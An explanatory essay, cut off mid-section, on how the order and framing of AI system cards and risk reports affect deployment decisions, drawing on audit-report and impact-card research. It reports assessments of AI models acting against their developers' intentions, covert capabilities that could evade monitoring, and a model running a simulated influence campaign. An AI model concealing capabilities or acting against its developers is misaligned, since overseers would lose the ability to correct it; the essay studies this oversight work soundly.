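# How the order and framing of AI safety evaluation reports affect deployment decisions

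## What AI safety evaluation reports are and who decides from them

An AI safety evaluation report describes what an AI model can do, how testers examined it and how much harm it might cause. It is written by the model's developer or by an organisation that tested the model. People inside and outside the developer use these reports to decide whether to deploy a model, deploy it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. The reports have become long. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one of 186 pages in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Many people who act on a report that long will read only part of it, so it may matter which part they read first and how the developer has worded it.

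### The documents

The oldest type is the model card, a short document describing one AI model: its intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because errors in commercial systems kept being discovered only after release, when they had already harmed people. One of their examples was commercial face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. Their card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. It starts with basic details and intended uses, gives the test results in the seventh section, and ends with caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues were aware that position matters, and wrote that a statement of intended use can "help frame" the statistics that follow.

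The format spread widely, though unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. The cards' writers left the evaluation and limitations sections blank more often than most other sections. The effect on downloads suggests that documentation influences which models users choose, though downloading a model is very different from releasing a dangerous one.

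System cards began as a response to a limitation of model cards. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out much of what happens to users. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), by Meta researchers, proposed documenting a system's parts and how they interact. Meta's first card covered how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI adopted the name for the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. AI developers now usually use "system card" to mean a longer report, published at release, on a model together with its safeguards and safety tests. Usage is still loose, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark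 evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) calls both model cards and system cards "model reports".

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months rather than with each new model, and must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) still described safety cases as an aspiration.

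All of these documents can include results from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes an early example. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

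### From a test to a decision

People who decide whether to release a model see very little of what the testers saw. The Virology Capabilities Test, in which the organisation SecureBio asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, illustrates how the rest gets left out.

Testers first run the model on the questions and record its answers. They choose the version of the model, the safeguards to leave on, the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none contained full details of elicitation.

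Evaluators then score the answers. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was not concealment. But a reader who saw only the tied scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

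*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results from many kinds of AI tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing. When several organisations had reported on the same thing, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards or no release. Much of the judgement happens at this step, because thresholds and tests rarely use the same units. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons, and no percentage on a virology test translates directly into that. Comparing a model's scores with experts'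 scores helps somewhat, but Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. A reader of Google's chart would see steady improvement and could easily miss that the model had reached expert level.

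Whoever then writes up the comparison leaves things out. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Wording can change how much reassurance a careful reader takes from the same tests. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic revised a passage to make clear that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system. Selection can also make a model look worse. OpenAI warned readers of the GPT-4 card that it had cherry-picked its examples to illustrate particular harms.

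The executive summary gives an overall verdict instead of individual scores. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* describes the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions of its own accord as "very low, but not completely negligible". Two readers could attach quite different probabilities to that phrase.

The people who decide on a release choose among a few options and weigh considerations that no test measured, such as benefits and competition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the later steps for one model, Astra. The company had thought Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. After running more evaluations, it came to believe that Astra did, and concluded that the model required stronger safeguards.

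### Who reads the reports

Company leaders decide whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and approve or reject any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

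OpenAI's leadership can override the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group; Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a call to end that power. OpenAI also has a board committee that can delay a release. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that company leadership briefs this committee on the safety evaluations. Leadership therefore chooses what the committee hears first, even though the committee oversees leadership's plans.

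Outside evaluators' judgement of a developer's claims depends on what the developer lets them see. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess the company's models and safeguards on site. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of.

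Regulators read safety evaluation reports to judge whether a developer is meeting its legal duties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Businesses read the reports to decide whether to buy a model or build on it. tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* gives the example of a review team that receives a thick package from a supplier and still cannot tell whether the results apply to the configuration it would use.

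Journalists choose which findings reach people who don't read the reports themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk, that of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) accurately reports in its headline that risks are rising and in the article below that the risks of the most serious harms are still low.

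People now also ask AI systems to summarise the reports. In *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, an article on another Anthropic report, NDTV placed three AI-generated points about Claude Opus 4.6 above the text. These included unauthorised emails and help with chemical weapons, but the overall verdict, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", appeared only in the body of the article.

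Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, found that they valued different details of the same results, and built separate research and policy views of them.

### Before and after release

An internal report informs the release decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the two executives receive the draft and the criticism together. At least 200 employees get the full final text, and the public gets a redacted version. When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment, by which time the executives will normally have decided.

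Public reports often appear with the release. OpenAI tested the launch version of GPT-4 internally on 10 March 2023 and launched the model four days later. Willison (2023) linked to the 98-page technical report, which contains the system card, on launch day, so outside readers of the report could not have influenced the launch. Reports can also come much later. Anthropic finished the main draft of its pilot risk report on 20 August 2025, about three months after releasing Claude Opus 4.

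If journalists or customers misread a public system card, that is not evidence that the executives who approved the model's release misread anything. After release, public reports can influence whether a business adopts the model, whether a regulator intervenes, and whether the developer adds restrictions or changes its plans for the next model.

### Order, anchoring, framing and spin

Researchers have named the ways presentation can shift a judgement. The examples below illustrate these effects, but experiments are needed to test whether experienced readers judge this way.

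- An order effect is a difference in final judgement caused only by the sequence in which people read the same evidence. Two board members read the chapters on attacks and on safeguards in opposite orders and come away with different estimates of the risk.
- Primacy is an order effect in which the earliest evidence weighs most. A system card opens with a long run of refused weapons requests, and the reader makes little of the later page on requests that got through.
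- Recency is an order effect in which the latest evidence weighs most. A reader finishes a model card on its caveats and remembers the model as weaker than its scores.
- Anchoring is the pull of a number or opinion seen first on later estimates. Someone who has seen o3's 59% on the easier virology test guesses too high for the harder one.
- A framing effect is a difference in judgement caused by describing the same fact in different words or units. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" alarms people who read that the risk is rising and reassures people who read that it is still low.
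- Spin is reporting that makes results look better than the evidence supports, whether or not anyone intends it. A summary announces that a monitoring system withstood red-teaming when the testers had attacked only one component.

### What should come first, and who should control it

The developer currently controls most of what a decision-maker sees. Its staff run many of the tests, select the results, write the summary and brief the board. Even risk reports, which the research organisation GovAI welcomed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, rely largely on self-reporting.

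People who think about these reports disagree about how to present the findings. Some would put the conclusion first, since a busy executive may read nothing else. Others want decision-makers to form a view from the evidence before they read the developer's conclusion. Advocates of fixed rules would prescribe what a report contains, how it is worded and how prominently each finding appears, rather than leave those choices to developers. Some doubt that layout matters much compared with clear thresholds, sound arguments and independent checking. They think the position of the summary makes little difference if the tests were poor or the people who checked them have no power to stop a release.

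## What current AI safety reports put first

AI developers follow no common layout for model and system cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 of them and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, with Anthropic's the longest. Some developers wrote mainly about capability benchmarks, while others gave more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of numerical tests they reported ranged from a handful to dozens.

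xAI published little of this kind until August 2026, when Grok 4.6 became the first of its models with an extensive card. Google has also been brief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards at length, compared two reports from late 2025. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, set Google's short overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro against 150 pages from Anthropic, and complained that both companies sometimes described a test and withheld the result. Order probably matters less in a short report, because people can finish it. But a short report also leaves out more of the evidence.

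### The first pages of a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company released in two forms on 1 September. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The four-page executive summary opens with the model's gains in coding, knowledge work and scientific reasoning, then explains the two forms and gives verdicts on catastrophic risk before any test results.

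Anthropic judges that the model can help non-experts make known chemical or biological weapons, a capability it labels "CB-1". It judges that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons, which would be "CB-2". It rates the risk from automated AI research as low, and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low rather than very low". The chapter on chemical and biological tests starts on page 17 and repeats its conclusions on page 32.

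The chapters after catastrophic risks cover cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, the safety of the model as an agent, alignment, the model's own welfare and, from page 166, capability benchmarks. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes capabilities before safety tests, but by June the company had moved the capabilities chapter to the end.

The order of the verdicts also changed between June and September. Three of Anthropic's summer cards begin their risk verdicts with misalignment: *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, and *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The Fable 5.1 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, put biological and chemical weapons first and misalignment last.

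The choice of chapter also affects where a worrying result appears. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a simulated influence campaign. The model scored in the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. The result appears in the summary under "Agentic safety", a page after the main threshold verdicts.

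Anthropic discusses limitations in several places in the card. It covers possible blind spots of its automated behavioural audit on page 106, just before the audit's main findings, and the reliability of the whole alignment assessment on page 127, after most of the results. The summary also contains some caveats, including that the model may be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

A report's summary can contradict its body. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June and corrected its executive summary on 25 June. The summary had given alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low", so the error overstated the risk rather than making the model look safer. For about two weeks, people who read only the summary could have come away with a higher risk rating than people who read the full section.

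Customers will often see the launch page before the card, if they open the card at all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) starts with performance and cost. Its safety paragraph begins with the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit. But the summary of the model's card reports that, in tests as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Both statements can be true because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also puts performance ahead of safety.

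### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards helps show what it could do if someone bypassed them or stole the model, while testing it with safeguards is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter. A low score means something different in each case, so readers need to know which version the testers used.

Anthropic reports both kinds of result in the Fable 5.1 card. It chooses Mythos or Fable depending on the test and labels the choice in each section, but the card describes Mythos 5.1 differently in two places. The executive summary describes it as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in biology and cybersecurity, while page 12 describes it as having "no safeguards". For some tests, Anthropic also uses a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards at all.

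Some results depend on whether the model receives extra safety instructions. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Its answers improved when Anthropic tested it on the company's chat site, which adds those instructions. A business that builds its own product on the model might not use them, and would need the first result more than the second.

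The summary of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card is clearer on this point. The paragraph that reports the low refusal rate also states that Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so readers can interpret the number without looking elsewhere for a definition.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Many headings in the contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", so readers can see conclusions before they reach the introduction on page 7. The executive summary of findings starts on page 9. A few pages on policy changes and unreleased models follow, and the misalignment chapter begins on page 17.

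In that chapter, Anthropic makes a structured argument. It describes the threat, defines its terms and defends eight claims between pages 27 and 65. The early claims mostly concern what the models could do covertly and how likely they are to have harmful tendencies. The fifth claim, on page 53, is the first to address safeguards. The section on limitations starts on page 67 and the overall assessment on page 71.

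The limitations section comes shortly before the final verdict, which seems like a good place for it if you read the chapter in order. But readers who stop after the executive summary won't reach it, because it begins 58 pages after the start of the summary. The distance matters most where a limitation bears directly on a claim. For example, Anthropic begins its case that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" on page 27, and warns on page 67 that they "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". Both headings are in the contents list, so an attentive reader could connect them early. Further limitations, on the monitoring of internal use, are in an appendix after the verdict.

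The layout has changed since the previous report. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the findings start on page 7 and the first risk chapter, then called "Sabotage", starts on page 12. The August report adds a section on changes to the company's policy between the summary and the first argument. The changes include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing ratings across the two reports needs this section, because a model's distance from a threshold can change when the threshold moves.

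Mowshowitz also points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covers the situation up to 15 July, about a month before publication, which he considers a long delay at the current pace of development.

### What outside evaluators put first

The evaluator METR tends to start with the conditions of its work. Its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) opens with a note on independence, which discloses that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR then lists the two claims it tried to assess, both about whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It also states that it did not try to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. It describes the evidence, which included five tasks run over ten business days, only after stating these limits.

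The executive summary of Anthropic's card for the same model covers this kind of work in a single sentence, stating that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". I don't expect one sentence to include all those conditions, but a reader who stops there could easily mistake the testing for a check on the threshold itself.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also begins with scope and access. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

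METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) combines the two approaches. It opens with a note on redactions, followed by a verdict in bold. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The qualification is in the same sentence as the verdict, so readers who stop there will still see it.

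| Document | What comes first | Verdict and evidence | Limitations | Order of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Capability gains and forms of release | Verdicts on page 2, weapons chapter from page 17 | Spread out, with sections on pages 106 and 127 | Catastrophic risks, cyber, harmful requests, agents, alignment, welfare, capabilities |
| Anthropic, August Risk Report | Contents list with claims as headings | Findings on page 9, first claim defended from page 27 | Page 67 for misalignment | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons |
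| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 launch page | Performance and cost | Safety verdict in the introduction, full evidence in the card | A clause near the end of the safety paragraph | Performance, then safety |
| METR, Opus 5.5 evaluation | Note on independence | Evidence before any verdict | Before the evidence | Automated research only |
| METR, review of the August report | Note on redactions | Verdict before the evidence | Redactions before the verdict, a qualification within it | Automated research only |

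### Separate pages, scorecards and trading cards

OpenAI's web format gives each test its own page, so readers can start on any page. This suits a specialist who wants one cybersecurity result, but someone who follows a link to a test may never see the introduction, which can contain information needed to interpret the tests. In the introduction for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) explains that it generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computation to answer. It tested Pro separately only where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. A Pro customer who went straight to a test page could miss that the score came from the standard setting.

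OpenAI used to offer a much shorter overview. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. In the August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated persuasion medium and the other three areas low. In April 2025 it dropped the two lower levels and kept only "High" and "Critical". As a result, an increase in risk that would once have moved a rating from low to medium no longer changes a model's label.

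Campsie and colleagues tried to compress the documents further in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of 28 trading cards covering models from nine developers. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opens with a capability score of 99, followed by results in reasoning and mathematics. Campsie and colleagues also want readers to compare safety evidence and spot gaps in reporting, but the most prominent number on this card is the capability score.

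Changing a report's layout can't make scores comparable when they come from different test settings, as the virology scores did. Campsie and colleagues add that developers often run entirely different tests. Putting such scores side by side makes them look more comparable than they are.

### Recurring words

Anthropic often describes a result as "comparable to" that of an earlier model, but the earlier model varies. In the summary of its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic compares the model with Mythos 5.1 on biology, with Opus 5 on harmful requests and with Fable 5.1 on the robustness of cyber safeguards. Each comparison may be sensible by itself, but a reader has to know how three older models performed to work out how safe the new one is.

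Another frequent phrase is "we treat". Anthropic says it treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which tells readers how the company will act but not how strong the evidence is. Anthropic also used "treat" in its June card, but in the Fable 5.1 card it wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". A reader who compared the three cards closely might think the evidence had become stronger and then weaker, although the practical classification had stayed the same.

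The word "low" has at least two uses. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 calls the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in automated tests low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The ratings in system cards and risk reports refer to the risk of catastrophe. A model could misbehave fairly often in small ways and pose little catastrophic risk, or the reverse.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "very low" for the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk as "very low" for Sonnet 5, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The August report then raised the rating to "low". In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The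 label therefore reflects the company's confidence as well as its estimate of the danger, and a reader who sees only the new label can't tell which of the two changed.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier.

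Outside reviewers have taken the difference between the two labels seriously. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for automated research. In November, it agreed with a rating of "low" for the mid-July models. Experiments on wording, covered in a later section, are better evidence of whether the difference affects readers' decisions.

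### How comparison with the last model can hide drift

Comparison with an earlier model is useful because, if a developer has already studied that model and released it without serious harm, much of the evidence should apply to a similar successor. Anthropic reasoned this way in July about Opus 5, which was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. But an assessment made this way depends on the older one. Three weeks later Anthropic published the higher rating, and a reader who opened only the July card would still have found "very low".

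A series of small improvements can also add up to a large one. If a developer releases five models in a row, each 10% better at some dangerous task than the one before, it can truthfully call each a modest improvement, yet the fifth is 61% better than the model that came before the first.

Three Anthropic cards from 2026 show how this could happen with automated AI research:

- In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers and that its capabilities were "on the expected trendline of improvement".
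- On 1 September, Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 well below its researchers and engineers, and described its effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends".
- On 22 September, Anthropic put Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1, still far from substituting for its staff, and reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI.

Although nothing in this sequence looks alarming, a model that is on trend can still cross a threshold, because a steady upward trend eventually reaches any fixed level. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This estimate may not measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's internal figures, but it is close enough to a doubling that "in line with trends" is little reassurance.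 Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold.

In a second example, from biology, Anthropic had teams of experts work on difficult scenarios with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without it. They estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Mowshowitz called the results a modest improvement all around and agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but doubted that this method would reveal a dangerous model in advance.

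Regular readers may be especially likely to miss gradual changes between cards, since they have good reason to skip what looks familiar. Mowshowitz has reviewed so many of these cards that the review of Mythos 5.2 concentrates on what is new, which is efficient but makes the previous card the baseline.

Scores on a fixed scale make drift easier to see. In the same biology exercise, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and readers can interpret that figure without comparing it to Opus 5.5. It would be even more useful if they knew which score would cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz asked Anthropic for that kind of clarity.

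## The case for putting the conclusion first

Mowshowitz reviews system cards at length, but most people who have to act on one don't have that much time. The average card in Campsie and colleagues' collection would take roughly two hours to read at 250 words a minute. If an executive, a customer or an official will read only one page, the testers' conclusion should be on that page. Otherwise they have to guess it from whichever results come first, and those may be capability scores.

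A conclusion in the first lines of an evaluation report is harder for a summariser to miss. Journalists, colleagues and AI systems all condense these reports, and their summaries can omit the conclusion. The three AI-generated points at the top of NDTV's article on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, left out Anthropic's overall verdict.

An early conclusion also helps people who read the whole report, since they know from the start which claim each test is supposed to support and can notice when it doesn't. It also commits the writer to a claim that others can show is wrong, which they can't do if the report describes twenty tests and never clearly states how dangerous the model is.

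People who handle urgent technical reports at work seem to want the conclusion first. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from security operations centres and related teams, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks and write reports for colleagues and managers. They used the interviews to draw up criteria for a good report. The first is the "clarity and persuasiveness of the bottom-line conclusion", listed ahead of accuracy and explicit assumptions. However, a persuasive conclusion can be wrong, and interviews like these are good evidence of what readers prefer but weaker evidence of what leads them to good decisions.

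### Why auditors now give their opinion first

Financial auditors have also debated whether to put the conclusion first, and an international rule now requires it. An auditor examines a company's accounts and writes a report for investors and others. The central part of the report is the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts are free from material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect people's economic decisions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) set the rule in ISA 700 (Revised), and the IAASB staff paper *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015) explains the choices behind it.

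The board changed its mind twice about order. In 2012 it suggested fixing the sequence of the required parts, but it dropped the idea after consultation, and its July 2013 draft left the order open. Countries have their own reporting rules, and some wanted to describe the auditor's responsibilities first, to give readers the context to understand the opinion. People who want an AI evaluation to open with its test conditions, as METR's often do, make much the same argument.

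Some respondents to the 2013 draft had the opposite concern, that so much flexibility could destroy the consistency between audit reports. They thought the opinion, at least, should come first because it matters so much to users. The board agreed, and all 17 members present in September 2014 voted for the new standards, which apply to audits of periods ending on or after 15 December 2016.

Auditors must now put their opinion first, followed immediately by the basis for it, which the board considered important context. The board prescribed headings for the other sections but not their order, and national law can still require a different layout. It said the opinion should come first because it is important to readers and because reports need to be consistent. It did not cite an experiment showing that investors made better decisions when the opinion appeared earlier in the report.

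Respondents also disagreed about where to put the long description of what an auditor does. Some wanted to shorten the report by moving it to an appendix or a website, while others thought nobody would read it there. The board allowed the move but kept a minimum statement in the report itself, including a warning that an audit is "not a guarantee" of finding every material misstatement. OpenAI's practice of giving each test its own web page also risks leaving the details unread.

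In an ordinary clean report, the basis section is short. The auditor names the standards followed, confirms independence from the company and states that the evidence was sufficient. Investors learn why the auditor felt entitled to give an opinion, but very little about what was difficult to judge. To cover that, the board added a section on "key audit matters", the matters the auditor considered most significant in the audit. Auditors of listed companies have to include it.

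Investors argued that key audit matters would help them understand the opinion and question management about the right things. Most of the companies that prepare accounts objected that auditors would reveal new information about a business, which is management's job, and that a list of worries could undermine the opinion or alarm the market. They also predicted that the descriptions would become boilerplate. The board kept the section and tried to make the descriptions as specific to each company as possible.

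A system card could do something similar with the few results that gave the evaluators the most trouble. Anthropic's inconclusive test of Mythos 5.1 in a simulated influence campaign would be a good candidate.

AI developers might also copy another of the board's choices. Its draft would have required every audit report to include a section on whether the company could stay in business. The final rule requires a separate section only when there is a material uncertainty about this. Readers are probably less likely to overlook a heading that appears only when something is wrong than one they see every year and learn to skip.

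### How readers use the new audit report

The IAASB reviewed the reform through a survey, a roundtable in September 2020, outreach to groups that use audit reports or deal with auditors, and a review of academic research. It reported broad support and concluded that the standards had met their objectives. This is encouraging, but the IAASB was assessing its own work, and people can support a layout that doesn't change what they do.

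Eye-tracking shows more directly what people read. In *The informational value of key audit matters in the auditor's report*, Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) gave participants audit reports with zero, one or three key audit matters and recorded where they looked. When the auditor had flagged a matter, participants found the related disclosures in the accounts faster and gave them relatively more attention. But participants who saw several key audit matters gave less attention to the rest of the financial statements.

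In one respect, this supports putting the conclusion first, since it suggests that a report's writer can direct readers to what matters. But if a developer's first page names three risks and the real problem is a fourth, readers may be less likely to find it than if the page had named none.

Other experiments suggest that flagging alone does little for understanding. Coram and Wang (2020), in *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision*, tested non-professional readers and found that key audit matters by themselves did not change the "expectation gap", the difference between what people think an audit does and what it does. In *The joint effect of investors' trait scepticism and the familiarity and readability*, more readable key audit matters helped less sceptical investors when the issues were unfamiliar, and more sceptical investors when the issues were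 familiar. The same first page may therefore work differently for a trusting customer and a suspicious regulator.

These three experiments show what happens when an auditor highlights particular issues. None of them varied the position of the opinion, so they only indirectly support ISA 700's requirement that the opinion come first.

### The impact assessment card experiment

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a short card and reports the closest experiment on AI documents, which compared the card with a longer report. The top of the card names an AI system, its purpose and its risk level under the European Union's AI Act. Below this are the system's benefits, risks and safeguards, followed by the data and models it uses. A code links to the full report.

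The study's participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each participant wrote one email about each of two systems, using a card for one and a full impact assessment report for the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. The developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system.

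Two of the study's authors then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A vague email that could have been about any AI system scored 1. A score of 5 required a clear recommendation, details specific to the system and a range of arguments.

| Group | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
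| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

These gains are large and not limited to beginners. Compliance experts, whose jobs come closest to reviewing a system card, improved by 1.28 points while spending about a quarter less time. One developer complained that the full report "didn't advise in any direction", which is the problem that people who want the conclusion first worry about.

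However, the ratings measured how well people argued, not whether they made the right decision. The study had no correct answer, so one email urging adoption and another urging rejection could both have scored 5. I also expect the scoring favoured the card somewhat, because the raters rewarded emails that covered risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card has a labelled space for each, so copying a point from every space would probably have helped.

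The card was also shorter and more visual than the report, and it displayed a risk level in the corner, so the experiment can't separate the effect of putting something first from the effect of cutting the text. The card didn't recommend anything either, because "high risk" under the AI Act is a legal category rather than advice against using a system. People given the full report finished the whole task in under ten minutes on average, whereas reading an average system card would take hours. A summary could be much more useful for a document that long, but it could also leave out much more.

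One developer found the card a little simple and suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Among developers and compliance experts, 58% preferred the card, compared with 70% of the public. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards should replace detailed reports, particularly where an organisation has to prove that it complies with a rule. They also cite an earlier study of AI model cards by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found short versions easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them.

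### Drug facts boxes

Medicine has tested summaries for longer, and it began with a problem much like that of the 186-page risk report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its reviewers' assessments of new drugs. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) write in *The Drug Facts Box* that these assessments typically run to hundreds of pages and are so badly organised and summarised that they are practically inaccessible. Doctors rely instead on the drug's label, which the manufacturer writes and the FDA approves.

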